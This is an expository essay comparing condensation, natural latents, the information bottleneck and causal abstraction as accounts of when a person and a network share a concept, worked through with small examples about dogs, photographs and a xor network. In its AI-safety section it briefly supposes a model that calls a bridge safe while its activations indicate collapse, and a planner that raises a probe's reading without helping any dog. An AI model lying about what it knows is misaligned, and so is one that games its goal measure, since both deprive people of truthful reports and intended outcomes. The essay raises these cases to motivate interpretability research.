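Abram Demski's review *Condensation* (2025) compares this to organising notebooks at an information desk. Each notebook has tags that list the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them, and the aim is to fetch as little text as possible. If fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, it is better to put the equations in a separate notebook with both tags. Otherwise, the clerk fetches the same material twice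 when a visitor asks about both subjects.

In the mathematical version, the questions are observables X₁, …, Xₙ and the notebooks are latents. Y_S is the latent that contributes to exactly the observables in the set S. Most of these latents are usually empty. The latents that contribute to an observable must together be enough to reconstruct it. The conditioned score for a set A of observables is

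score(A) = Σ H(Y_S | all Y_T where T contains S and more), summed over every S that overlaps A.

The entropies are conditional because a clerk who fetches a specialised notebook also fetches the more general ones that have all its tags, so the specialised notebook does not need to repeat their contents. The score is at least H(X_A), the joint entropy of the observables in A, because the fetched latents are enough to reconstruct those observables. If the score equals H(X_A) for every A, the condensation is perfect.

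### Four dogs in two litters

Suppose we have four photographs, each of a different dog. All four dogs are the same breed, either collie or retriever. Dogs 1 and 2 come from one litter, and dogs 3 and 4 from another. Dogs from the same litter have the same coat color, either dark or light. Each dog is either sitting or standing. A fair coin flip decides the breed, each litter's coat color and each dog's pose. Each photograph shows the dog's breed, coat color and pose, so it contains 3 bits.

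The natural way to organise this puts the breed in a latent for all four photographs, each litter's coat in a latent for two photographs, and each pose in a latent for one. The table compares its score with three alternatives:

| Photographs asked about | Lowest possible score | Breed, coats and poses separate | Each photograph stored whole | Everything in one latent | Breed shared, the rest stored by photograph |
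|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| 1 and 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| all four | 7 | 7 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

Only the first arrangement is perfect. Putting everything in one latent is ideal for someone who asks about all four photographs, as in ordinary data compression, but wasteful for someone who asks about only one. The last arrangement stores each litter's coat colour twice.

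These four photographs have no exact natural latent. We can read the breed from any of them, but it doesn't mediate between them, because littermates also share a coat colour. The breed and both coat colours together do mediate, but no single photograph shows both litters. A condensation can still describe this structure, because it isn't limited to one variable.

A condensation is perfect exactly when its latents can reconstruct the observables and two further conditions hold. First, any single observable that a latent contributes to must determine that latent, as any photograph of a litter reveals the litter's coat. Second, each latent must be independent of every other latent that isn't below it, given the latents above it, which are those that contribute to all the same observables and more. Here, the coats of the two litters are independent given the breed.

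### What two good condensations agree on

Suppose Alice and Bob both have perfect condensations of the same observables. Eisenstat proved that for any set S, Alice's latent for S and all her latents above it together determine Bob's latent for S and all of his above it, and vice versa.

The proof resembles that of the central bound for natural latents. Bob's latents that contribute to both photographs 1 and 2 mediate between them, and we can work out Alice's latents that contribute to both from either photograph alone. A mediator between two observables determines anything that we can work out from each of them separately, so Bob's latents determine Alice's. The same argument applies to three observables. Bob's latents that contribute to the first two determine Alice's latents that contribute to all three, and so do his latents that contribute to the third. These two groups of Bob's latents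 are independent given the latents they share, so the shared latents must already determine Alice's. Larger sets work the same way.

Exact natural latents are a special case, as Gillen and Daniel Chiang showed in 2026. For two observables, we put the natural latent L at the top, where it contributes to both, and store each observable in a latent of its own. The scores are then

score(X₁) = H(L) + H(X₁|L) = H(X₁) + H(L|X₁)

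score(X₁,X₂) = H(L) + H(X₁|L) + H(X₂|L) = H(X₁,X₂) + H(L|X₁,X₂) + I(X₁;X₂|L).

Each score's excess over its minimum consists of redundancy and mediation errors. If L is an exact natural latent, the condensation is perfect. If each error is at most ε, the excess is at most 2ε. Since no latent is above L, the agreement theorem implies that Alice's and Bob's natural latents determine each other, which is the uniqueness result for natural latents.

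Conversely, for any group of observables in a condensation, the latents that contribute to more than one of them together form a weak natural latent. This means that we can recover it if any one observable is missing, but perhaps not if more are. For the four photographs, it contains the breed and both coat colours, and we can recover them from any three photographs.

The agreement theorem gives a weaker guarantee for latents lower down. Suppose a standard collie has a dark coat and a standard retriever has a light one. Alice has a latent for whether the first litter is dark, and Bob has one for whether the litter has the standard coat for its breed. Both condensations are perfect, because each latent takes 1 bit and Bob's latent and the breed together determine the coat. As the theorem requires, Alice's breed and coat latents together determine Bob's breed and standard-coat latents.

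But the two coat latents share no information. If we learn only that a litter is dark, the chance that it has the standard coat is still 50%, because we don't know the breed. So we can match a concept between agents by itself if it is a single natural latent, but if it is part of a larger structure, we have to match it together with everything above it. The theorem can show that Alice and Bob know the same things about the litter without showing that Bob has the concept of a dark coat. The score gives no reason to prefer one coat latent to the other.

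### When a perfect condensation is impossible

Demski points out that some observables have no perfect condensation, or even an approximate one. Suppose we flip two coins independently, then place a third heads up if they differ and tails up if they match. Any two of the three coins are independent, so no pair shares any information that could go into a common latent. But if we store the coins separately, the score for all three is 3 bits, although their joint entropy is only 2 bits because any two determine the third.

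Demski also notes that the theory ignores how much computation is needed and depends on the clerk receiving several questions at once. If each visitor asked only one question, the clerk would do best to store each answer separately, and nobody would need shared notebooks. Demski prefers to think of the observables as questions of interest, because dividing observations into variables already imposes concepts on them. In another version of the theory, the observables are particular strings of data and their complexity replaces entropy, so two agents could compare latents without first agreeing on probabilities.

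Perfect condensation also requires each observable on its own to determine all the latents that contribute to it, but one roll of a die can't determine the die's bias. *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) proposes a looser standard, almost perfect condensation. It limits the number of latents, requires only that a large enough group of observables nearly determines each latent, and allows small departures from independence. In one example, each observation is the sum of rolls of two dice from a set of biased dice. A single sum reveals little about either die, but many sums together reveal the biases of all the dice.

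Two almost perfect condensations agree more closely if the latents in each are well separated, meaning that any two contribute to sufficiently different sets of observables. Eisenstat expects a theorem that pairs the latents one to one when both condensations are well separated. Without that condition, each of Alice's latents would correspond to a small group of Bob's, and vice versa. Pairing the latents wouldn't remove the ambiguity about coats, even if each litter had a thousand dogs.

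Good separation may be rare in the scenes that people and vision models look at. In Eisenstat's example, we can work out a tree's overall shape without looking at a particular branch only if that branch is much smaller than the tree, but real trees have limbs of every size in between. He also suspects that the colours of points in a natural visual scene will often have no almost perfect condensation.

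A random walk shows what kind of agreement might remain. A particle moves one step left or right at random every second. Alice summarises its path by recording its position at the halfway point, then halfway through each half, and so on. Bob does the same but divides the time at different points. Both sets of latents are sensible and have exactly the right independence properties. Bob's first latent, the position after 45% of the time, might not match any of Alice's, but she can estimate it well from a few of her latents at nearby times. Eisenstat asks whether this few-to-one correspondence is the best any theorem could establish here.

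One researcher has used the conditioned score to compare ways of extracting features from neural networks. On artificial data with seven planted concepts, a sparse autoencoder got 86% of the way to the best possible score. But principal component analysis, an older method, scored better when GPT-2 small had to track which of 50 words came first in a prompt. The autoencoder had split "which word came first" into separate yes-or-no features for individual words, and all of those features belonged to the same set of observables. The experiment did not test the agreement theorem. One could test it by training two autoencoders from different random starting points and checking whether, if both score well, they find the same latents for the same observables.

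## The three theories applied to the same small system

So far, causal abstraction, the information bottleneck and natural latents have each had separate examples, which makes it hard to tell whether they conflict or address different questions. All three apply to a system of three random bits, which is small enough to check by hand.

Suppose a photographer takes two pictures in the same place. S is 1 if the place is a park and 0 if it is a studio. A is 1 if the first picture contains a dog, and B is 1 if the second one does. All three are independent fair coin flips, so dogs are as common in the studio as in the park, unlike in the earlier photo archive. Each picture shows the place and whether there is a dog, so the two observables are X₁ = (S, A) and X₂ = (S, B).

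A small network looks only at the first picture and flags anything odd, meaning a park without a dog or a studio with one. Its output O is therefore S xor A, where "xor" stands for exclusive or. It has two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, S − A)

h₂ = max(0, A − S)

The output is 1 if either unit is above 0.5. Geiger and colleagues use the same pair of units inside a larger network to check whether two inputs are equal.

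| First picture | S, A | Hidden state (h₁, h₂) | Output O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studio, no dog | 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Studio, dog | 0, 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Park, no dog | 1, 0 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Park, dog | 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0 |

### The natural latent and the two bottlenecks

Each picture contains 2 bits, and the two together contain 3, so they share 1 bit, which is the place, S. Once we know S, whether one picture has a dog is independent of whether the other does, so the mediation error is zero. Either picture is enough to determine S, so both redundancy errors are zero too. S is therefore an exact natural latent, and the only one apart from relabelling.

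The network's output, O, would be a very poor latent for the two pictures. The second picture contains no information about A, so H(O|X₂) is a full bit. O also doesn't mediate between the pictures. If we know that O is 1, the first picture shows either a park without a dog or a studio with one, and we can tell which from the second picture. The pictures therefore still share 1 bit, as they did before we learned O.

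To apply the information bottleneck, we compress the first picture and must choose a target for the compressed description to predict. If the target is the second picture, a park with a dog and a park without one give the same forecast of it, so they merge, and the best description is S. If the target is the network's output, the park with a dog merges with the empty studio because both give an output of 0, and the best description is S xor A. S would use 1 bit but provide no information about the output, since half of all park pictures and half of all studio pictures give an output of 1.

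Two people could therefore compress the same picture perfectly and end up with independent descriptions. If one person's description is S and the other's is S xor A, knowing one leaves a full bit of uncertainty about the other.

The causal bottleneck gives a third answer. Editing the first picture to show a studio doesn't change the second picture, so no description of the first gives any control over the second, and the causal bottleneck keeps nothing when the second picture is its target. It keeps S xor A when the output is its target, because editing the first picture changes the output. Simoes and colleagues tested a similar case in which an outcome depends, with some noise, on whether a number is odd or even, and their algorithm found the odd-even distinction in every run. In a harder test, the outcome depended on the sum of two bits, and a third variable affected both the outcome and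 one of the bits. The algorithm found the sum in 98% of runs.

### Swapping the hidden states

One swap that tests whether the hidden layer has a variable for S xor A uses the empty studio as the base and the park without a dog as the source. Copying both hidden units from the source changes the hidden state from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and the output from 0 to 1, as predicted. All 16 combinations of base and source give the predicted output, and the swap changes the output in 8 of them.

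S fails the same kind of test. The base is the empty studio and the source is the park with a dog. If the layer stored S, copying S from the source to the base would turn the empty studio into an empty park, and the output would become 1. But both pictures produce the hidden state (0, 0), so copying any part of that state, in any coordinates, leaves the output at 0.

No alignment map can fix this. Twelve of the 16 combinations include at least one of the two pictures that produce the same hidden-layer state. The output must be wrong in half of those twelve, because the layer is in the same state in two cases that require different outputs. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for S is therefore at most 10/16, or 62.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

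A probe would give a more favorable result, since it could identify the place correctly 75% of the time. The active unit reveals the place when the output is 1, but the hidden state carries no information about it when the output is 0, so the layer carries half a bit of information about S. The network doesn't use this information, since its output is the same whichever unit is active.

The clean failure depends on the layer losing information. Sutter and colleagues proved that any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it, but their theorem assumes that different inputs always produce different activations. Suppose we change the first unit to max(0, S − 0.99A). The park with a dog now gives the state (0.01, 0) instead of (0, 0), and every output is the same as before. A lookup table like the one in their proof could then make S pass all 16 swaps, but a rotation like those Geiger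 and colleagues use in distributed alignment search could not. Swapping between two states that are 0.01 apart moves the state by at most 0.01, far too little to push a unit past 0.5. Whether the altered network counts as having the concept of a park therefore depends on which maps we allow.

Even in the original network, another hypothesis passes besides S xor A. It gives each unit its own variable, "park without a dog" and "studio with a dog", and sets the output to 1 if either is true. This model correctly predicts the result of every swap of a single unit, including the swap that turns both units on, which no picture does. The formula "park or dog, but not both" fails because its first step has to distinguish the empty studio from the park with a dog. So causal abstraction rules out some algorithms that give the right output on every picture, at least in a network this simple.

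The information bottleneck could not make that distinction, because it depends only on the probabilities of the pictures and the outputs, and these are the same for every network that solves the task. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* found a similar limitation when it scored more than thirty measures, including the bottleneck objective, on ten simulated systems with agreed explanations and deliberately broken alternatives. Only causal measures reliably distinguished the valid explanations from the broken ones, and only when they also tested whether the variables left out of an explanation had no effect. This result counts against the bottleneck as a test of mechanisms, but not as an account of which information is worth keeping.

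### A noisy second picture

Suppose the second picture is blurred, so that 10% of the time it seems to show the wrong kind of place. The network never receives the second picture as input, so the causal abstraction analysis stays the same.

The natural latent suffers badly. S still mediates exactly, and the first picture still reveals it, but the second picture leaves an uncertainty of

H(S|X₂) = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 = 0.469 bits.

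If Alice's latent is S, the bound proved earlier guarantees only that Bob's latent leaves at most 0.469 bits of uncertainty about hers, almost half of a one-bit concept. Bob's latent can reach this bound. For example, if his latent is the place that the blurred picture seems to show, it mediates perfectly between the pictures and leaves exactly 0.469 bits of uncertainty about S.

A blank latent is nearly as good as S by this standard, because the pictures now share only 0.531 bits.

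Grouping several noisy observables together helps, as it did with the rolls of a die. Suppose the second observable consists of five blurred pictures, each of which is wrong 10% of the time independently of the others. We can work out the remaining uncertainty from how the five pictures split:

| Split | How often it happens | Uncertainty about S | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 59.05% | 0.0003 bits | 0.0002 bits |
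| 4–1 | 32.85% | 0.015 bits | 0.0049 bits |
| 3–2 | 8.10% | 0.469 bits | 0.0380 bits |

The total error is 0.043 bits, less than a tenth of the error with one picture. Nearly all of it comes from the 3–2 splits, which are no more informative than a single picture.

For the bottleneck, let the target be the place that a single blurred picture seems to show. A description T of the first picture provides less than one bit about this target for each bit it keeps. The largest possible ratio of bits provided to bits kept is called the contraction coefficient. Polyanskiy and Wu's *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (2015) gives its value as (1 − 2δ)² for a bit that flips with probability δ, which is 0.64 when δ is 10%. Each bit that T keeps therefore adds a penalty of 1 to the bottleneck's objective and a reward of at most 0.64β, so the best T keeps nothing unless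 β exceeds 1/0.64, or about 1.56. The photo archive had the same threshold because a dog in one of its pictures was, in effect, a copy of the setting with a 10% error rate.

Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck* that the threshold is always 1 divided by the contraction coefficient. When they trained networks to tell handwritten zeros from ones with 20% of the labels flipped, the networks learned nothing until β reached about 3.25. The formula gives 2.78 for digits that a network can separate perfectly. A network with too little capacity needs a higher β, because digits that it can't separate act as extra noise.

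More than half a bit of shared information can thus be worth nothing to an agent with a low β. Guo (2026) proved in *A Sharp Mutual Information Bound for Binary Pairs* that two yes-or-no variables with a threshold of 1.56 or higher can share at most 0.531 bits, which makes this example the extreme case.

The threshold also connects the bottleneck to natural latents. Polyanskiy and Wu cite a 1976 result that, for variables with finitely many values, the contraction coefficient is below 1 exactly when the graph linking values that can occur together is connected. As we saw earlier, the graph is connected exactly when only a blank latent is perfectly redundant. Without the blur, the graph has separate parts for the park and the studio, the threshold is 1, and S is an exact natural latent. Any blur joins the two parts, so the threshold rises above 1 and S is no longer an exact natural latent.

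With a high enough β, the information bottleneck recovers S from the first picture as accurately as we like, however blurred the second picture is, provided it isn't pure noise. But the redundancy error for natural latents remains unless we change the observables.

### Information that no single part contains

Critics object that the redundancy-based theories miss information that several parts hold only jointly. For example, we can drop the place, keep the two dog bits, A and B, and add a note, C, which is 1 if exactly one of the two pictures contains a dog (C = A xor B). Any two of these bits are independent but together determine the third, as with the three coins that had no perfect condensation.

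The three variables have no exact natural latent. A redundant latent would have to be a function of A and also a function of B. Since A and B are independent, only a constant qualifies, and a constant doesn't account for the 1 bit of dependence among the three variables.

Allowing small errors doesn't help. If each of the three bits leaves at most δ bits of uncertainty about the latent, the latent can contain at most 2δ bits, because A and B are independent. It can then remove at most 4δ bits of the dependence, so its mediation error is at least 1 − 4δ bits. If δ is 0.05, the latent leaves at least 0.8 of the 1 bit of dependence unexplained.

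The information bottleneck and causal abstraction can both capture this kind of information. A bottleneck that compresses A and B jointly, with C as its target, keeps A xor B. For causal abstraction, swapping activations in the network's hidden layer showed that the layer encodes S xor A.

The objection matters because many familiar concepts seem to be joint in this way. An atom in a dog could be in the same state if it were in a cat or an elephant. The position of one machine arm may fit two different tasks, so we have to look at several arms to know what the machine is doing.

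One reply is to group the observables differently:

| Observables | Natural latent |
|---|---|
| A, B and C separately | none |
| A and B together; C | C |
| A and C together; B | B |
| B and C together; A | A |
| A and B together; B and C together | all 2 bits |

The same reply works for the network. S xor A was a very poor latent for the two pictures, but it is an exact natural latent if the observables are the first picture and the network's output. For the dog, the observables could be large chunks of tissue instead of atoms, or successive frames of a video that each show the whole animal.

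We could also weaken the redundancy condition. If we require only that any two of the three bits reveal the latent, then A and B together qualify, but this latent is just a complete description of the system. An intermediate condition might suit the dog better, such as requiring that most random samples of 2% of its atoms reveal what it is. But exclusive-or codes can hide a message so that any 2% of the variables reveal it and any smaller sample reveals nothing. These codes require each variable to hold an enormous amount of information, so a useful theorem might still be possible for variables of limited size.

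Regrouping the bits shows that natural latents can represent joint information, but the theory then loses much of its advantage over the bottleneck, which was that nobody had to choose a target. In the table, the three ways of separating one bit from the other two give three different latents, and any two of these are independent. Choosing to separate C has the same effect as choosing C as a target. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture the observables as separated in time or space, although their proofs don't require this. Dividing a system that way is sensible for gases and gears, but if the two pictures and the note are three separate objects, it produces the one division in the table that has no natural latent.

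### What the analyst still has to choose

In causal abstraction, the analyst supplies the high-level hypothesis and decides which maps to allow. The analyst can use the swaps to reject a hypothesis but not to find one. Even for exclusive or, Méloux and colleagues counted 56 formulas of limited depth, and they note that researchers have no systematic way to decide which candidate algorithms to test.

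In the information bottleneck, the analyst chooses the target and β. Tishby and colleagues recommended trying a range of values for β, and we can use the threshold to decide where that range should start. We have no similar way to narrow down the target.

With natural latents, the analyst chooses how to divide the world into observables and how much error to accept. Even ten variables can be split into two groups in 511 ways, and each split can have a different natural latent or none.

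| Theory | Free choices | What difference they make in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Causal abstraction | Hypothesis and permitted maps | S xor A passes and S fails, but S can pass under a lookup table if the hidden layer keeps a trace of 0.01 |
| Information bottleneck | Target and β | The second picture gives S and the output gives S xor A; with the blurred picture as target, a β below 1.56 gives nothing |
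| Natural latents | Division into observables and permitted error | The two pictures give S; the first picture and the output give S xor A; with one blurred picture, S qualifies only if we accept an error of 0.469 bits |

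## What each theory needs before it can say that a human and an AI share a concept

The sentence "this person and this network share the concept 'dog'" becomes a different formal claim in each theory. Each claim requires premises about both the person and the network, and the premises about the person are usually harder to check.

### Causal abstraction: one model of two minds

In causal abstraction, the claim is that there is a high-level causal model M with a variable D, for "dog", such that

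M is an abstraction of the person under a permitted map τ_h, and of the network under a permitted map τ_n.

Part of the person's mental state and part of the network's activations then correspond to D, and changing either part has the effects that M predicts.

How much this tells us depends on what else M contains. Suppose M consists of a picture, D and a spoken answer that always equals D. We can then match D with the answer, so any human or AI that sorts the pictures correctly satisfies the claim. The claim is stronger if D also affects what sound someone expects and whether they keep their distance. A network that used the ears to choose its answer and size to judge danger would then fail on small dogs, because no single value of D could account for both responses.

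The maps have to be restricted, since otherwise any two systems that behave alike would count as sharing a concept. Nobody knows which restriction suits a brain. Neuroscientists usually fit linear maps to brain recordings, which some researchers consider too permissive and others too restrictive. Geiger and colleagues think the right restrictions may differ markedly between biological and artificial systems. If so, a researcher has to choose one for each system before looking for a match.

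The claim also requires interventions on a person's mental state. Changing the picture intervenes on the input, so it shows only which answers go with which pictures and leaves Quine's problem unsolved. Telling someone that a blurred shape is a dog comes closer, because they may start to expect barking even though the picture is the same. But the remark also changes other beliefs, such as beliefs about what the speaker has seen, whereas a proper intervention would set D and affect other beliefs only through D.

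*Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) compares two networks directly by copying part of one network's state into the other. Each network has its own rotation, and the receiving network should behave as the copied value requires. Grant runs the swaps in both directions and reports the lower accuracy. In one experiment, small networks read a series of symbols and had to respond with the same number of symbols, that number modulo 4, or that number rounded to a multiple of 3. Each network fitted a high-level model with a single variable for the number, but networks trained on different tasks represented the number differently. One possible reason is that a network that answers modulo 4 doesn't need to distinguish 1 from 5. So two agents can each have a variable that we would label "number" without having interchangeable states.

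Grant also developed a version for a system that researchers can record but not alter, such as a brain. When a swap should put that system in a certain state, the method searches the recordings for a state with the right values and trains the rotations to produce something close to it. In a test where a network stood in for the brain, this worked better than two older methods. Grant could check the result only because the network could be altered. Checking it in a real brain would require some way to stimulate the brain, such as using light to activate cells.

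### The bottleneck: the same problem and the same solution

For the information bottleneck, let T_h be the person's compressed description of a picture X and T_n the network's. The claim is that both are close to optimal for the same X, the same relevance variable Y and a similar β, and that

H(T_h|T_n) + H(T_n|T_h) ≤ ε.

The inequality is necessary because two descriptions can be equally efficient and still divide the pictures differently. The inequality works only for descriptions with little noise. If an encoder records the wrong setting 10% of the time, two independent runs disagree 18% of the time, and each leaves 0.68 bits of uncertainty about the other. For noisy encoders we need a measure like gNID, which compares the agreement between two systems with each system's agreement with itself.

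The information bottleneck needs the least access to the person's mind. We can show the person and the network the same pictures and record which category each one chooses. But someone who says "dog" has usually also noticed the dog's size and colour, so the word shows only part of what they kept. The person and the network also need to encounter the same things about equally often. At a low β, which favours compression, the best description merges rare inputs before common ones, so someone who lives among wolves may keep a distinction that a network trained on pets discards.

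The premise about Y is the weakest. Researchers who study colour words assume that a speaker wants the listener to identify the colour. No single target is as plausible for "dog", since people want to know whether an animal will bite, whom it belongs to and what to call it. We could list a few candidate targets in advance, find the one that best explains how a person categorises some pictures, and test it on other pictures.

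Knowing what a network learned to predict may not tell us what its compressed description tracks. *The Predictive-Causal Gap* (2026) studies encoders optimized to predict their own next value when a system and its surroundings influence each other. An encoder that tracks only the system is optimal only if the two are exactly decoupled, and the paper argues that the information bottleneck does not solve this problem. If the same happens with pictures, a person and a network could share an efficient variable that mixes dogs with leads and parks.

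### Natural latents: agreement about two observables

For natural latents, the claim has three parts. The person and the network give the same probabilities to two observables,

p_h(X₁, X₂) = p_n(X₁, X₂),

they divide the world into X₁ and X₂ in the same way, and each has a latent L with

I(X₁;X₂|L) ≤ ε, H(L|X₁) ≤ δ and H(L|X₂) ≤ δ.

Each latent then determines the other to within ε + 2δ bits.

Wentworth and Lorell require the agents to agree only about these two observables, but many networks don't meet even this premise. A network that labels pictures assigns probabilities to labels, not to pictures, so it has no distribution over X₁ and X₂ for a person to agree with. A network that fills in the missing half of a picture does have one. People don't report probabilities for whole pictures either, but we could show them one half and ask which of two completions is more likely.

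It is also hard to find observables for which "dog" is the natural latent unless someone sorts the animals first. Some pairs need no sorting, such as photographs of a mother and her grown offspring. But these photographs share information about the breed and perhaps the coat as well as the species, so their natural latent contains more than "dog".

Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect different minds to find natural latents where they exist. A mind with limited capacity that predicts one observable from the other has reason to use the smallest mediator, and a mind that can't rely on seeing every part of a scene has reason to track what every part reveals. They also point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, so babies must have narrowed down the possible meanings before hearing the word. This supports the idea that people share a small stock of candidate concepts,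 but a network that processes whole pictures at once may have neither of the two reasons to find natural latents.

People and networks will never agree exactly about X₁ and X₂. A lemma that Wentworth and Lorell prove for other purposes shows how much this matters. Let κ be the KL divergence D(p_h‖p_n), and suppose that the network's latent mediates exactly in its own model. If we keep the network's rule for inferring its latent but draw the observables from the person's distribution, the mediation error is at most κ. The central bound then becomes

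H(L_h|L_n) ≤ κ + H(L_h|X₁) + H(L_h|X₂).

A small disagreement about predictions therefore makes translation only slightly worse. We can't say the same about representations in general, as we saw from the networks that Nielsen and colleagues constructed.

### When predictions agree only on familiar pictures

The KL divergence is an average, so κ can be small even if the agents disagree badly about something rare. Suppose X₁ is a picture and X₂ is whether the animal in it barks. The person and the network agree on 99% of pictures. The other 1% were taken at night, and for these the person assigns a bark a probability of 90% and the network assigns it 10%. The divergence for night pictures is 0.9 log₂ 9 − 0.1 log₂ 9 = 2.54 bits, which contributes only 0.025 bits to κ. If we then use the network only on night pictures, κ becomes 2.54 bits, and the bound guarantees nothing about a concept that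 contains 1 bit.

Causal abstraction has the same weakness, because a grass detector passes for a dog detector when dogs and grass always appear together.

Checking the premises therefore includes testing new kinds of input. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a child who has learned hierarchical equality from one pair of shapes and one pair of faces. If she understands sameness in general, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. If she fails, her mental state represented, at best, sameness within some limited domain. To test "dog", we could use sketches, statues, recordings of barking and breeds that neither agent has seen.

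They also cite evidence that finding causal variables inside a language model helps predict how it will handle unusual versions of a task. For example, someone who has found how a model checks whether a price lies between two numbers has reason to expect the same procedure to work for prices in Turkish lira. But the procedure only works if the model converts the new input into the variable the procedure uses, and interventions on familiar inputs can't show whether it will.

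### Having the information or using it

Even if all these premises were true, the theories could still disagree about whether a network has the concept, because a network can contain information that doesn't affect its answers, as the earlier examples with probes showed. The information can even appear in the model's final scores, as in a small example from *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026). The correct answer Z is 0 or 1, equally often. A model gives answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of Z − 2, which is −2 or −1. It always chooses answer 0, although the correct answer can be worked out from the second score.

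*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) distinguishes three properties that researchers often confuse. A representation encodes a variable if the two share any information. The variable is decodable if some permitted method can recover it accurately enough. A network uses the variable if intervening on it changes the output. None of these guarantees the next. For example, if a network stores only the square of a number, it encodes something about the number, but no method can recover the number's sign.

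Large gaps between information and use also appear in trained networks. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examined a network that solves Sudoku puzzles, mazes and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Linear probes could read many task variables from its states, but removing the directions the probes found had about as little effect as removing random ones. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches both ways in image networks that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping the parts of the state that correspond to the objects changed the answer, although probes found little information about the count there. In the last layer, probes could read the count accurately from those parts, but swapping them no longer changed the answer.

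Brains also contain information that a given task does not use. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. A network state that matches a brain recording might therefore match activity unrelated to the person's judgment.

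The bottleneck and natural latents define a match by information, and causal abstraction defines it by use. The best argument for defining it by information is that use depends on what an agent is doing. A vet and a postal worker both know what a dog is, though one examines dogs and the other avoids them. If they had to use the concept in the same way to share it, few people would share any concepts. Use can also vary within the same agent. *The Objective Decides* (2026) studied networks that predict how physical systems move, and found a direction that held a conserved quantity such as energy. Changing the value along this direction had no effect on one kind of output and a large effect on another. It would be odd to conclude that the network gains and loses the concept of that quantity depending on which output we look at.

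The best argument for requiring use is that something can contain information about a concept without having the concept. A memory card full of photographs contains everything needed to tell which ones show dogs, but nobody thinks the card has the concept of a dog. Defenders of natural latents can reply that redundancy and mediation rule out most of what is on the card, but those conditions don't require the card to use what remains.

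How a system uses a state also helps explain mistakes. Geiger and colleagues adopt three criteria for saying that a state represents something: it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and the state can be wrong. Suppose a wolf at dusk puts a network in its "dog" state, and the network then predicts barking and suggests throwing a stick. We would naturally say that the network mistook the wolf for a dog. If we looked only at the information the state carries, we could say that it correctly indicates "a dog, or a wolf at dusk".

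Causal abstraction alone does not settle whether a network's concept is "dog" or "dog, or wolf at dusk", because a high-level model with the second variable fits the network better. Geiger and colleagues suggest that we might still prefer the simpler model, because it may predict more, or because the larger system treats classifying the wolf as a dog as an error and tends to correct it. The second reason is useful for comparing networks with people, because someone who learns that the animal was a wolf takes back the word "dog", and we can check whether a network does the same.

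A reasonable compromise is to require that each agent use the information, though not necessarily for the same purpose. The vet and the postal worker then share the concept, and the memory card doesn't have it.

### What reading beliefs and setting goals require

For AI safety, the right standard depends on what we want to do with the concept. Suppose a model answers that a bridge is safe, but a probe finds information in its activations that the bridge is about to collapse. That information is enough reason to close the bridge, even if it doesn't affect the model's answer. A test that counted only what affects the answer could miss it.

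To say that the model believes the bridge is unsafe, and is therefore lying, we need evidence that it uses the internal state that represents the danger. For example, the same state might lead the model to route its own delivery trucks another way. Probes alone can mislead here. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites work in which highly accurate probes relied on the format of a task. A probe for truth could similarly learn surface features common to the true statements in its training set.

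Pointing a goal at a human concept is more demanding. If we want a system to keep dogs safe, its planning has to use a variable that matches what people mean by "dog". Attaching a probe for healthy dogs and telling the system to maximise the reading isn't enough, because the system may find situations that raise the reading without helping any dog. The match therefore has to hold in the unusual situations that a capable planner might bring about, and agreement on familiar pictures is poor evidence that it will. The variable also has to include the distinctions people care about. If it doesn't distinguish a sleeping dog from a dead one, for example, even perfect control over it won't give the system the right goal.

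### Finding a candidate by redundancy and testing it by intervention

We could combine the strengths of the theories in one test. We first choose two observables and look for a state in the network that we can estimate from either one and that accounts for what they share. Then we swap this state between inputs and check whether the name, the expected sound and the judgment of danger all change as they should. Finally, we repeat the swaps with a new kind of input. With people, we can check whether they recover the same information from each observable alone and whether their answers change together when we tell them they were wrong.

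Searching for the variable by redundancy before testing swaps removes some of the freedom that makes causal abstraction trivial. The lookup table in the triviality proof depends on the answers that an algorithm should give after each swap. In the combined test, we decide which value each picture has without looking at those answers, so a researcher can no longer adjust the variable until the swaps succeed. We still need a limit on the maps, because this does not settle which activations to copy.

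For the small network that flags odd pictures, the combined test's first candidate is the place, which is the natural latent over the two pictures, and the swaps correctly rule it out. But S xor A, which the network uses, is never a candidate. The combined test is therefore better at rejecting false matches than at finding every concept a network has.

We could also start with a state that affects the output and then ask what information it carries. The work on counting networks supports doing both, because a swap can change the answer by passing on an intermediate signal that is not a count.

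### Passing on a concept with a few examples

Hu's proposal needs neither a shared probability distribution nor a relevance variable. It uses Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), which is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y. Hu treats an agent's whole experience as one long string I and a concept as a part of it. Suppose I is a photo album, A contains all the dog pictures and B contains the rest. Hu calls the three a determination because any two are enough to reconstruct the third.

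Many useless divisions also pass this test. We could encrypt the album with a random key of the same length, and then any two of the album, the key and the encrypted album would determine the third. Hu excludes such cases with a measure of waste called excess information:

excess = K(A) + K(B) − K(I).

If the album takes 1,650 kilobits to describe, the dog pictures 900 and the other pictures 800, then describing the two parts separately takes 50 kilobits more than describing the whole album, perhaps because both parts show the same park. For the key and the encrypted album, this excess would be about as large as the album.

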